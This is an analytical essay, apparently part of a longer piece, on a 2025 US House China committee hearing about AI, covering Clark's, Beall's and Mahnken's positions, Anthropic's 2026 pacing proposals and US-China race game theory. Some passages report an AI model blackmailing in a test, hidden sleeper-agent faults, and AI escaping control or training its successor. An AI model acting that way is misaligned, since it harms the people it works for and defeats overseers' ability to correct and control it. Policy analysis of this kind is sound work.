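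In 2026 Anthropic again focused on AI's dangers at home. In February it gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In May Clark said there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

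On 4 June Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published a post on AI that does AI research, and CNN interviewed him that evening. He compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and said, "I don't have a brake pedal, and surely at some point" people might want one. The news reports went further than he had. Isidore (2026) quoted the interview accurately in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, but the headline had Anthropic calling for a "global freeze". Fortune (2026) described the company as "urging an industrywide pause".

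The post, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, asks for less than that and does not mention a brake pedal. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but the post does not commit Anthropic to stopping alone. They argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less because it would only change who was in front. A meaningful pause would need laboratories in several countries to agree, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

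Even so, Clark had moved from wanting to slow China down in 2025 to wanting, a year later, a system that would let the United States and its rivals slow down together. He had also expanded the warning he gave Moran, writing with Favaro that rare faults in existing models could "compound as the models build their successors" until people lost control.

Six days later Anthropic reversed the answer Clark had given Khanna a year earlier, when he thought it too early to require tests. Clark had suggested a transparency framework to LaHood, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called transparency alone "no longer sufficient". Amodei wanted the law to require tests for several dangers, including loss of control, and to let the government block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company kept to what Clark had told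 Moulton about state laws. It asked Congress not to block them without a "rigorous" federal law, Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. In an essay published with the proposals, Amodei worried that early actions on AI were "at least a year out of step" with its progress.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A fault like the one in the blackmail test would probably not meet that standard. It appeared only in some runs of a test set at a fictional company, so officials would struggle to show that such harm was imminent,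 even if the model was about to start work on its successor.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. He thought the draft might even make it harder to legally prevent a dangerous release than under current law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would also override some state laws and that Anthropic had promised to revise that wording. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a company spokesperson defended its "sensible policies".

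The draft is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had asked for in June. There is a case for a high threshold, though, because officials could abuse a power to block models if it were easy to use, and a modest bill is more likely to pass.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November, he proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with the same sort of access as employees, and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.

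Anthropic would start unilaterally by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic was also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that 14 days was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Clark's testimony gives this criticism some support, since he told Dunn that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single model for a sleeper agent. Better tools may have shortened that work since, but two weeks is not long to look for a fault that a model might pass on.

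### How the forecast and the tests turned out

AI advanced about as fast as Clark had told Congress it would, though his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is an image and can't be matched to an exact date. At the time of the hearing, Anthropic's best model was well behind an experienced engineer at speeding up the training of another model. By April 2026, in what appears to be the same kind of test, Claude Mythos Preview made the training code run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needed four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warned against reading these numbers as real-world speedups, but the gap between the model and a person is still large.

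Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had worked on it for about a week and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, using roughly $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. All this happened before the summer of 2026, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had been "advancing drastically fast" since then. Clark had not forecast full self-improvement for 2026, and it had not arrived by December, when Amodei was still proposing ways to prevent it.

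The tests that Clark wanted ready before powerful AI were due in about June 2026, but they fell behind schedule. In September 2025 Clark was still calling it "vital" that the government develop tests that people would broadly accept as legitimate. In June 2026 a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law was still a draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and Anthropic was still asking Congress to require independent safety tests. CAISI and the companies may have agreed on some tests by then without announcing a standard set. At the end of November, when powerful AI was due by Clark's timetable, Amodei still listed testing and auditing among the things Congress should require.

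## Mark Beall's position: a second race that no country can win

Jack Clark told the committee that beating China would not be enough. Mark Beall said the United States was in two races at once, one of which no country could win.

Beall described two races. In the first, which he called the race for commercial dominance, the United States and China compete for economic, military and diplomatic advantage, and he thought America could win. The second is the race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). In his written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he described it as "humanity against time and our own creation" and wrote that it "cannot be won – only survived".

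### Why he thought only one race could have a winner

Beall described the commercial race as great power politics "played with new pieces". The leading country has richer companies and better weapons. It benefits from having the best AI because that AI is a tool that follows instructions.

The first country to build a superintelligence might not be able to control it. Beall gave his fullest reasons for this view on 31 May 2025 in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to AI engineers and other technologists (Beall, 2025). He said that nobody yet knew how to build advanced AI systems "that we can reliably steer", and that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

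That is a good reason to say that nobody can win yet, but "cannot be won" is a stronger claim. Beall was describing what people could do with "current technological understanding", and he wanted the government to fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, presumably because it might succeed. If the research succeeded, a country could build a superintelligence that obeyed it, and Ritchie Torres's prediction that the first country to reach ASI would set the rules for everyone else would look much more plausible. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) supports the stronger claim by arguing that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence, but that is much harder to establish.

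Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, offer a better defence of Beall's conclusion, because their argument doesn't require control to be impossible. They accept the usual reason for racing, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival who believed this would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, or to steal the results and keep pace. The advantage would also be decisive only if the system improved very fast, since rivals could match slow progress. Fast improvement would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if control worked, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country.

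In May, Beall had warned that nations might launch pre-emptive wars and that AGI could concentrate enough power to threaten constitutional checks and balances. He made neither point in his opening statement to the committee. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists war and loss of control as risks, along with the simpler risk that the United States might come second.

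### Protect, promote, prepare

Beall's programme had three parts. "Protect" meant keeping American technology away from the Chinese military. He cited a think-tank report that smugglers had moved about 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. "Promote" meant getting AI to American soldiers and intelligence officers faster and selling it to allies. "Prepare", his answer to superintelligence, meant measuring the danger and possibly talking to China about it.

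The first two parts mostly concern the commercial race, but Beall suggested a link to the second race when Darin LaHood asked about state AI laws. He said the "relative velocity" of the two countries was what mattered, so if the United States slowed China down, it could accept some federal guardrails and still keep its lead. This is sensible, because a lead gives a country time to make its systems safer. But Beall spoke only of maintaining the lead. He never told the committee that the United States should be willing to give some of it up, which it would have to do to use the extra time for safety.

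He also warned Ashley Hinson about "the open source issue". When an American company publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers can download them and run the model on chips they already have, which makes the export controls less effective. Beall asked how capable "weaponizable" systems would have to be before publishing them became unacceptable, but he did not suggest a threshold. Publishing a superintelligent model would carry another risk, which he didn't mention. If the model turned out to be faulty, the company could withdraw it from its own servers but couldn't recall the copies.

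Beall was similarly brief with Seth Moulton, who asked how to reach international norms for AI. He named three areas in which the United States needed to decide what it wanted, but proposed no rules for them. The first was strategic stability, since AI might invent missiles or missile defences that upset the nuclear balance. The second was lethal autonomous weapons, on which the Pentagon had issued a directive in 2012. The third was superintelligence, but he ran out of time.

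Beall's most concrete proposal was for Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for loss-of-control and "weaponization" risks. Clark had also asked for confidential federal testing, but Beall named loss of control as one of the things to measure. Secrecy would keep dangerous findings from spreading, but American officials would have trouble persuading China in a negotiation with evidence they couldn't show.

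Beall's remark to Ro Khanna about jobs fits awkwardly with the rest of his position. He said that many AI companies openly aimed to replace all humans at all jobs, and he feared that people would become "unemployable". He distrusted the industry's talk of a universal basic income and thought such a digital utopia would end in "the gulag". thezvi was delighted that someone had finally said this. But AI could cause mass unemployment while remaining under its owners' control, even if America won the commercial race, and the rapid adoption that Beall wanted under "promote" could bring it sooner.

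### What changed between the talk and the hearing

| | Talk, 31 May | Written statement | Spoken statement, 25 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone win the superintelligence race? | No, "only survived" | No, "only survived" | Not addressed directly |
| Dealing with China | A "grand bargain" and an AGI treaty | A treaty may be needed; open to a narrow dialogue | A narrow dialogue if uncontrollable systems appear imminent |
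| Classified testing | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Nationalising AI development | Plan for it as a possibility | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Beall softened his position on China each time he stated it. By the time he spoke to the committee, he had dropped the treaty and attached a condition to the dialogue. He also assured members that he was not proposing to send Beijing a "Facebook friend request". His written statement had described an "existential crisis", but he now called it "a crisis".

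Beall's spoken statement was blunter in other ways. He said people "may lose control of" very advanced systems, a phrase that isn't in the written version, and he restored the call for classified testing.

Beall included the treaty in his written statement to the committee but left it out of his spoken one, and the texts don't show why. The committee distrusts China, and he may well have thought its members would react badly to a treaty, but he can't have been trying very hard to hide it, because he had already sent the members the written statement. Lack of time doesn't explain the omission either, because the spoken statement was longer. He may have decided that a conditional dialogue was easier to defend aloud, or he may have come to prefer it.

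His later conduct suggests that he was still interested in talking to China. In April 2026 he spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with two other American policy specialists, discussing loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and industry representatives. The trip was unofficial, and they did not wait for uncontrollable systems to appear imminent before going. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that cooperating on such risks "is not a concession".

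In May, Beall had said that AGI mattered more than competition with China and that export controls were perhaps too late, though he still wanted to tighten them. In June, he told John Moolenaar that keeping smuggled chips from Chinese companies was among "the most critical national security issues of our time". These statements can both be true, but members who heard only the June version would have come away with more confidence in chip controls than Beall had shown a few weeks earlier.

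The new condition on talks is a more serious problem. Beall had said in May that AGI might be only three years away, and negotiators would need time to agree on how to check each other's work. The first official US-China talks on AI, in 2024, had made little progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If the two governments waited until uncontrollable systems seemed close, talks would begin when each had the most reason to fear that the other was about to finish.

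Katzke and Futerman give an example of how badly that could go. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead. A government that considers defeat by China as bad as human extinction will go ahead.

### Whether a country can speed up in one race and hold back in the other

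In May Beall said the country had to "dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second". This is difficult because the same companies compete in both races, with the same chips and often the same models.

There is a good case that a country can compete in the first race without entering the second. Much of what Beall wanted to promote was the wider use of AI, and a government can give its soldiers and officials better tools without training a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a general technological lead over China does not require a project to build ASI. They think a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. But an ASI project would need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and no economy would depend on ASI before it existed. China may already be treating the two races separately. Chan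 (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told the same committee that Chinese policymakers aimed to make use of AI rather than to achieve AGI.

Katzke and Futerman also think that countries could trust each other enough to hold back. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so a country could hold back despite considerable doubt about its rival.

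The numbers are invented, however, and the result depends heavily on the 2 for racing alone. If that value were 9, holding back would be the better choice only if a country thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. If it were 11, racing would always be better. Beall and Torres disagree about this value. Torres's prediction implies that it is very high, while Beall thought the first country to reach ASI would probably face a catastrophe. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding shared risks such as misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

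Another approach is to make coming second less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, without disrupting American progress. In the illustration, this would raise the value of coming second above 0.

NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, offers an argument against Beall's position: AI is a general-purpose capability, so an agreement that counts and caps it like a class of weapons will not work. It adds that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. A treaty limited to superintelligence would partly avoid these objections, but only if inspectors can tell what a data centre is being used for.

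*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the computation used to train a model and having inspectors track the chips. It judges that these measures would have been technically sufficient at the time, but that progress in AI could weaken them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how such limits could be undermined. A government could split a large training run among small data centres or disguise training as ordinary use, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed.

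Beall had seen part of this problem in May, when he pointed out that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, requires no enrichment plant and leaves no radiological signature. But at the hearing he told Dusty Johnson that developers would in the future train AI "in a distributed fashion" and that this could serve American interests. Distributed training might help with the electricity shortage, but it would make the deal he wanted with China harder to verify.

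Even perfect inspection of chips would not solve the problem posed by the models themselves. A model that writes excellent software is valuable in the commercial race, and the same skill helps it design its successor, which is the red line Beall drew for Nathaniel Moran. By late 2026 this overlap was part of ordinary work at AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. It proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute, which would help outsiders see how quickly a company was moving towards that red line.

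Companies have also found it hard to choose what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company set limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model captures the patterns in text after the first stage of training. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that this measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within such a limit and still produce a much better AI researcher.

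Beall was right that the races have different goals. A country can want the best AI industry without wanting a superintelligence. But to hold back from superintelligence, it would have to restrict its largest training runs or its use of AI to improve AI, and either would set it back somewhat in the commercial race. This setback may be smaller than it looks, since RAND, a policy research institute, argues that countries that manage AI risks well may gain an advantage over those that don't. It would also matter less if China accepted the same limits. In September 2026, when Clark (2026) summarised a new RAND strategy for superintelligence in *Import AI 473*, it was still an open question whether countries could restrain AI development at all.

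Beall's two-race strategy therefore depends on the agreement with China that he played down when he spoke to the committee. Without it, an American company that speeds up to win the commercial race will usually also be speeding up towards superintelligence.

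## The competition-first position: the greater danger is moving too slowly

For Thomas Mahnken, the panel's scholar of military strategy, the greater worry was that Americans would not move fast enough. He did not mention superintelligence or AI systems that escape human control. Chairman John Moolenaar, Ritchie Torres and Zach Nunn also put rivalry with China first, as did a commission that had asked Congress in November 2024 to fund a race to AGI.

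Moolenaar opened the hearing by saying that the country was "in a new Cold War" and that either free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the future of AI. He wanted an "America first AI policy" that would defend American industry, enforce "airtight" export controls and keep authoritarian regimes from misusing American technology. He acknowledged that AI brought "real risk", but every danger he described came from China.

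A good reason to put that danger first is that it already existed, while nobody had yet built a superintelligence that people could lose control of. Smugglers were moving chips into China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi told the committee that Huawei was developing AI to "trigger a Uyghur alarm" so that the authorities could arrest Uyghurs.

### Mahnken's two ways to fail

Mahnken began by saying it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop, how people would adopt it or what the consequences would be. He then described China as a "fast follower", whose innovation system depends on absorbing and improving other countries' work.

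He thought the United States could fail in two ways. It could "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtook it, or it could carelessly let China "poach our innovations and steal our data". Both dangers fit his description of China as a follower, which can catch up when the leader slows down or when it can copy the leader's work.

He wanted to combine defence, by restricting data and technology, with offence, by having the government create demand for AI in areas vital to national security and the economy. He didn't want to copy China's methods, since "we will never out-authoritarian the authoritarians". He supported export controls, which he had worked on in his first defence job, but warned Moolenaar that they would not be enough because Chinese companies would improve.

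Mahnken did not explain why uncertainty favours speed. One reasonable argument is that rules officials write in advance may address the wrong danger, while companies that use a technology find out what goes wrong and can fix it. Fixing problems as they appear works for most faults, but not for loss of control, which by definition people cannot correct afterwards.

Mahnken also treated uncertainty as a reason to doubt an international agreement on AI, but not as a reason to doubt the case for moving faster. When Seth Moulton asked which norms such an agreement must contain, Mahnken said that the uncertainty meant any agreement was a long way off. Moulton began to move on in case Mahnken had no answer, and Mahnken said, "I wish I did." If nobody can predict AI well enough to say what a treaty should forbid, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that moving too fast is the safer mistake.

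His warning about theft has held up better. Exactly a year after the hearing, the same committee held another on Chinese economic espionage. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reported that witnesses said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, though others cautioned against broad measures targeting China.

In November 2026 Moolenaar and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. They compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning from Congress because it was cheap and worked. Nunn, who had worked against Huawei as a counterintelligence officer,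 had made the same comparison at the hearing. He warned that the Chinese company Zhipu wanted to lock emerging markets into Chinese systems before Western companies arrived.

But the joint report gives less support to Mahnken's fear of caution. The chairmen found that American businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and because no American open-weight model could compete at the price. Safety testing of the most powerful American models did not cause those choices.

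### Trust, markets and war

Mahnken did want restraint, and he expected American culture to provide much of it. In his written testimony, he called the United States a high-trust society whose companies would build AI to make individuals more effective. He said its armed forces treat war as an art with people at its centre, which makes them cautious about new technology. He called China a low-trust society and expected the Communist Party to use AI to tighten its control.

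Mahnken told Darin LaHood that too much of the conversation about AI was about "all the bad things that could happen". He said people had faced similar fears over nuclear technology, and that the country needed to "move forward in a responsible way". But a few minutes earlier he had told Moolenaar that nuclear materials "were highly restricted from the very beginning", as was the know-how, and that this had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. So his example of responsible progress relied on strict government controls as well as a trusting society.

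Mahnken also saw a danger in too little regulation. When Neal Dunn asked him what mistakes Congress might make, his first answer was "just to let the free market rule", and he recalled the remark, usually attributed to Lenin, that capitalists would sell communists the noose to hang them with. His second was overregulation, which might stifle American enterprise. Moulton, who spoke next, concluded that Congress needed a balance between no regulation and too much.

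Moulton may have read more into this than Mahnken meant. The remark about the noose is about selling things to an enemy, so Mahnken was probably defending limits on trade with China and not safety rules for American developers. He accepted that government sometimes has to regulate new technology, but never said when. He didn't endorse the moratorium on state AI laws, telling LaHood he would want to know more about the details.

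Mahnken's most vivid warning about AI was that Chinese commanders would trust it too much. He said the People's Liberation Army, China's military, treats war as a science and looks for the perfect answer. After Nunn described a Chinese system that generates battle plans, Mahnken said his main concern was that China's leaders might "delude themselves" about what AI could do, perhaps over Taiwan. He said it could be a way for them "to not win a war but get into a war".

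This is a serious danger even if an AI system obeys its instructions, because it could still give confident but bad advice and help to start a war. The United States faces the same danger, since an American commander who fears that the other side will decide faster also has a reason to leave decisions to a machine. Nunn recognized this and said that "the same challenge is true for the United States". He had introduced the AI PLAN Act, a bill to give the federal government a single AI strategy.

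### Whether safety costs speed

Dusty Johnson stated the disagreement between Mahnken and Jack Clark most directly. "It seems to me that safety and speed are conflicting values," he told Clark, reasoning that prioritising one means giving up some of the other. He asked how great the risk was that getting safety right would stop the country from winning.

Clark replied that people buy cars because they know airbags and seat belts will protect them. Carmakers had enlarged their market by inventing safety technology and competing on it, and he expected AI companies to do the same. "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here," he said. He argued that safety would make American AI more attractive than China's.

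Johnson wanted to believe him and said he didn't think of it as a zero-sum game, but that resources were scarce and the country needed some urgency about winning. He then asked Mahnken whether prioritising safety "to too great a degree" could slow America down. "Absolutely. Absolutely," Mahnken said. He feared that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong, and suspected that China was not having a similar conversation about the risks.

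Johnson had made the question easier for Mahnken by asking about an excess, since too much of anything is a mistake. But the witnesses were talking about different kinds of safety, and each was right about the kind they meant.

Clark was right about the kinds of reliability that customers will pay for. A company whose assistant invents figures or threatens a manager will lose business to a company with a better assistant. Amodei later called this a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Clark also told Nunn that shared standards would help American companies sell abroad, because foreign buyers would trust their products.

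His comparison with cars is imperfect, though, because a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, whereas an AI system that escaped control could harm people who had never bought anything from its developer. Customers have less reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. The US government has also required seat belts in new cars since 1968, so carmakers did not fit them in every car just because buyers wanted them.

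Mahnken was right about tests that delay a release. If checking a model for a hidden trigger took a month, as Clark had told Dunn, an American company that waited for the result would cut its six-month lead over DeepSeek to five months. The lead would stay at five months if the company trained its next model during the wait.

Safety testing slows development more when each model helps to build the next. Suppose a company can produce a new model every three months. If it must test each one for a month before using it to work on the next, it produces three models a year instead of four and falls further behind schedule every year. But testing also matters most in this situation, because a faulty model could pass its fault on to the next.

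Sometimes a test will reveal a fault that nobody knows how to fix. The company then has to cancel the release or postpone it indefinitely, and has no safer product to sell in the meantime. Clark's answer to Johnson did not cover this case. Later in the hearing, he seemed to accept some conflict, telling Ro Khanna that compulsory testing illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

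By September 2026 Clark's company had come to share Johnson's view that safety could slow AI development. In his call for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that risk prevention needed "time to keep up". Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Supporters of the competition-first position did not. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praised President Trump's instincts after a run of posts about winning. The two sides now disagreed about whether to accept slower development for the sake of safety.

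### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Torres compared the contest for ASI to the American race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb and predicted that the first country to reach ASI would set the rules. He then asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was a false analogy.

Clark thought it partly was, since private companies had built the leading systems, but he wanted to copy how the Manhattan Project had prioritized essential resources. For AI these were energy and computing power, which he wanted inside the United States so that the most powerful systems would be "under the full U.S. security umbrella". Mahnken had just warned Johnson that data centres would be targets wherever they were.

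Congress had received a detailed version of Torres's idea seven months earlier from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

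The Commission proposed that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's system, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first. Neither measure concerned testing AI systems or keeping control of them.

The Commission's definition of AGI was also unusually demanding. It began with systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which a system that only equalled people would not do. This second part is close to what Torres and Mark Beall called ASI, so the Commission was recommending a race to something that Beall thought nobody could yet control.

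The USCC argued that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power, especially where the first to succeed gained a lasting advantage. It also found that the United States already led in AI models and total computing power, while China was advancing rapidly. The United States could lose that lead, but the case for an emergency programme is weaker than it would be if the country were behind.

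Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios that the programme would work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. That partly answers Clark's objection, because the government can direct a project without running every laboratory. But AI companies own their models and usually decide when to release them, whereas the government owned the bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compared the heads of these companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She wanted to give the government more time to deal with the dangers of AI, which is hard during a crash programme.

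The Commission has since turned to narrower proposals, although Kuiken and fellow commissioner Randall Schriver now lead it. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary of the Commission's November 2026 report, mentions no AGI programme. The AI proposals it describes include independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models for sensitive uses. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity America needed.

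### Who would control the superintelligence

Torres's prediction assumes that America would control its ASI, and the comparison with the atomic bomb fails on this point. A bomb does nothing until someone uses it, so the country that built the first one could decide what to do with it. A superintelligence that acted against its makers' wishes would not let them set rules for anyone.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raised this problem in reply to Amodei. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, he asked, why assume that the United States "will still control it"? The question is even harder for Torres, because the more powerful AI must be to fulfill his prediction, the harder it is likely to be to control.

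Nobody at the hearing asked Torres about the fear that people could lose control of AGI. Axios did ask Kuiken about it, and he replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront and discuss. When Axios asked about regulation, Schriver said he would be more concerned if Americans were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

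Kuiken addressed which government should have AGI, but the worry was that neither government would control it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, similarly told Politico in September 2026 that he would "rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots". In *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, Nellis (2026) was appalled by the remark. Cruz's preference also doesn't address loss of control, since the United States would not control an American-built robot that had stopped taking orders.

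Kuiken's preference is defensible even if the builder might lose control. Suppose that somebody will build ASI anyway, and that the chance of losing control is the same in either country. Who builds the system then makes little difference if control fails, but if control holds, a democracy is in charge instead of the Chinese Communist Party. On those assumptions, it is better for America to be first, however large the risk.

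This is a good argument for wanting America to win, but it doesn't show that America should go faster. Speed could make losing control more likely, because a country in a hurry has less time to find faults and more reason to use a system it doesn't understand. Going faster makes sense only if it reduces the danger from a Chinese victory by more than it increases the danger of losing control. Mahnken, Torres and the Commission gave reasons to fear a Chinese victory, but none of them estimated how the extra speed would affect the chance of keeping control.

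## Whether the China frame helped or distorted the concern

In the days after the hearing, several people who worry about advanced AI wrote about it as good news. Members of Congress had talked about machines escaping human control at a hearing on how to beat China. The China frame, which treats AI policy as a contest between the United States and China, may have made the subject easier to raise, but it may also have shifted the worry from AI to China.

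### How people reported the hearing

Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that members had shown an awareness of AI that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". He remembered a similar burst of interest in the spring of 2023, but thought this one was "more grounded, more action-oriented, and more durable". He admitted this might be wishful thinking.

*You should update on how DC is talking about AI* argued that the range of ideas politicians could discuss without seeming extreme was shifting fast, and that policymakers already knew AI was a big deal, so campaigners should move on to telling them what to do about it. A week after the hearing, Future Perfect's *The One Big Beautiful Bill is one big disaster for AI* (2025), published by the news site Vox, reported that many observers saw 25 June as the day Congress began to take advanced AI seriously. It found the members' concern "surprisingly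 strident and detailed", but contrasted it with the tax and spending bill that the Senate was finishing at the same time.

By contrast, the Fox Business article gave no sign that anyone at the hearing had talked about losing control of AI. It quoted Raja Krishnamoorthi's warning that China would use AGI to "surveil and suppress us at every turn", and his line that this nightmare should wake Congress up, but left out the other half of the nightmare, a rogue AI army. Mark Beall spoke mainly about superintelligence, but the article quoted him only on the danger of a regulatory overreaction like the one he blamed for America's shortage of nuclear power.

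All these writers quoted the hearing accurately. Loss of control took up only about a tenth of the questioning, so a reporter could leave it out and still describe most of what happened. The enthusiasts sometimes heard what they hoped to hear. For example, Transformer and Future Perfect both quoted Dusty Johnson's remark that anybody who felt no urgency was "not paying attention", but Johnson never said that his urgency was about losing control of AI.

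### Why talking about China might have helped

A member who warns of an AI catastrophe at a hearing on regulation will soon have to say which rules he wants, which tends to divide the parties. At a hearing on national security, members of both parties expect to hear about disasters, and a Republican can say that an AI system might get out of control without seeming to ask for a new regulator. Nathaniel Moran did something like this when he praised American innovators before asking about AI systems that do their own research.

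Linking a subject to China also gets it attention. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, describing an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She meant this as a criticism, but the same tactic could also help people promote a neglected cause.

A more principled argument draws on Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman quote. Sears studied why great powers fail to treat threats to all humanity as security emergencies. He pointed out that no nation can survive the end of humankind, so an existential threat to humanity is also a threat to national survival. If that is right, a committee concerned with national security has good reason to discuss loss of control, and Jill Tokuda asked the sort of question it should ask.

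Katzke and Futerman partly agree with Sears, but add that a state may judge that removing a threat to humanity would expose it to a more likely threat from a rival. Discussing a danger as a matter of national security doesn't guarantee that states will prioritize it.

It is also hard to show that members needed the China frame to start discussing loss of control. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had discussed it before a Senate judiciary subcommittee two years earlier. Hashim himself noted that the former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had recently published warnings about AI, and neither had done so through a hearing on China. The forum post also mentioned a letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws from 250 policymakers, half of them Republicans, so Republicans and Democrats could agree even about regulation.

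Buttigieg and Murphy are both Democrats, however, and the China frame may have mattered more for Republicans. Neal Dunn and Moran might never have raised the subject at a hearing about regulating American companies. Anthropic's published experiments also contributed, because Dunn and Krishnamoorthi both asked about them. Without that research, a hearing on China would probably have stayed on chips and DeepSeek.

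### How it might have distorted the concern

A member who begins with the rivalry will naturally look for something the United States can do to China, such as imposing export controls, rather than for a way to address faults in American models. This may be why Dunn's question about Claude ended in a discussion of sabotaged Chinese models, and why Moran wanted a red line for the Chinese even though the danger he described could arise in any country.

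thezvi found most of the hearing to be "orchestrated rhetoric that assumes the conclusion", namely that what matters is whether democracies beat authoritarian states. Speakers often measured victory by market share, without explaining how selling more AI would bring it about. The post still ended by calling the hearing "a start", so its author thought that the China frame had both crowded out the concern and left some room for it.

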